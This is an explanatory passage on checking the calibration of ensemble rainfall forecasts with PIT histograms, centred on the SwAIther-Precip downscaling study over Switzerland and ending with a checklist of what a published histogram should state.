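Forecasts on a fine grid contain many dry points, and how these are handled can dominate a pooled histogram. In *SwAIther-Precip*, Assouline, Koch and colleagues (2026) forecast six-hour rainfall over Switzerland on a 1 km grid, up to six days ahead. They start from a single forecast by AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model. A neural network corrects the coarse rainfall field, and a generative model then adds fine detail that differs between the 12 ensemble members.

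They assess calibration with randomised PIT histograms and measure departures from flatness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form, this is the average of h ln h over the bars, where h is a bar's scaled height. For small departures it is close to half the average of (h − 1)², so Heinrich's limit of 0.1 for the average of (h − 1)² corresponds to a divergence of about 0.05. Like χ², the divergence does not depend on the order of the bars.

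The study treats values below 0.1 mm in six hours as dry in both the members and the observations, so the thresholds match. But it also sets every member to zero wherever the corrected coarse field is dry. Any rain that falls there exceeds all 12 members and is counted at the right-hand end of the histogram. The two networks chosen for the full system recovered rain in only 19% and 42% of the coarse grid cells where AIFS had missed it. False alarms, which push PIT values to the left, were about 18 times as common as misses in the AIFS forecasts, and the networks removed about 65% of them.

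All 12 members also share the large-scale pattern of the single AIFS forecast. They can differ in where a shower falls within a rain band, but not much in where the band lies. At a lead time of six days, the band's position is often the main uncertainty, so these ensembles are likely to be underdispersed at long lead times. Plotting a separate histogram for each lead time would test this.

Assouline and colleagues removed observed rainfall fields in which more than 99.5% of the grid points were dry, because the networks learn little from them. In a test set, such a filter would make perfect forecasts look miscalibrated. If every forecast correctly gives a 20% chance that the whole region stays dry, and otherwise a 50% chance of rain at each point, the dry probability at a point is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Without the wholly dry fields, only 50% of the remaining cases at that point are dry.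 The PIT histogram then has a height of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 to the left of 0.6 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 to the right, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts gave too little rain.

Camilletti and colleagues used the same dry limit, 0.037 mm per hour, for all the models in their study of IRENE radar nowcasts (forecasts for the next few hours), which makes the models' rank histograms comparable. Comparing histograms between studies is harder because their dry limits differ. Rain at 0.037 mm per hour adds up to 0.22 mm in six hours, more than twice the Swiss limit, so the same weather can count as wet in one study and dry in another.

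### What a published diagram should state

- **Zero treatment.** The caption should name the plain, randomised or interval PIT, or the rule for tied ranks. If the analyst used random draws, it should give the number of repetitions.
- **Threshold.** A dry limit needs an amount and a period, such as 0.1 mm in six hours. Readers also need to know whether it applies to both forecasts and observations, and whether the analyst applied it again after correcting the forecasts.
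- **Bins.** Besides the number of bins, the caption should mention any cut in the vertical axis. Vogel and colleagues cut their histograms at three times the flat height and printed the full height of the tallest bar.
- **Sample.** The number of wet cases matters as much as the total, because only wet cases test the amounts. The text should also say which cases the forecaster used for fitting and how the split was made.
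- **Dependence.** The caption should say how any band allows for overlapping totals, neighbouring stations and repeated lead times. For their coarse-grid scores, for example, Assouline and colleagues resampled blocks of about two weeks and kept all lead times for the same date and hour together.
- **Grouping.** A pooled diagram should list the seasons, places and lead times it combines. If there are separate panels for dry, light and heavy rain, the caption must say whether the forecast or the observation decided the group, since perfect forecasts do not give flat panels when the observation did.
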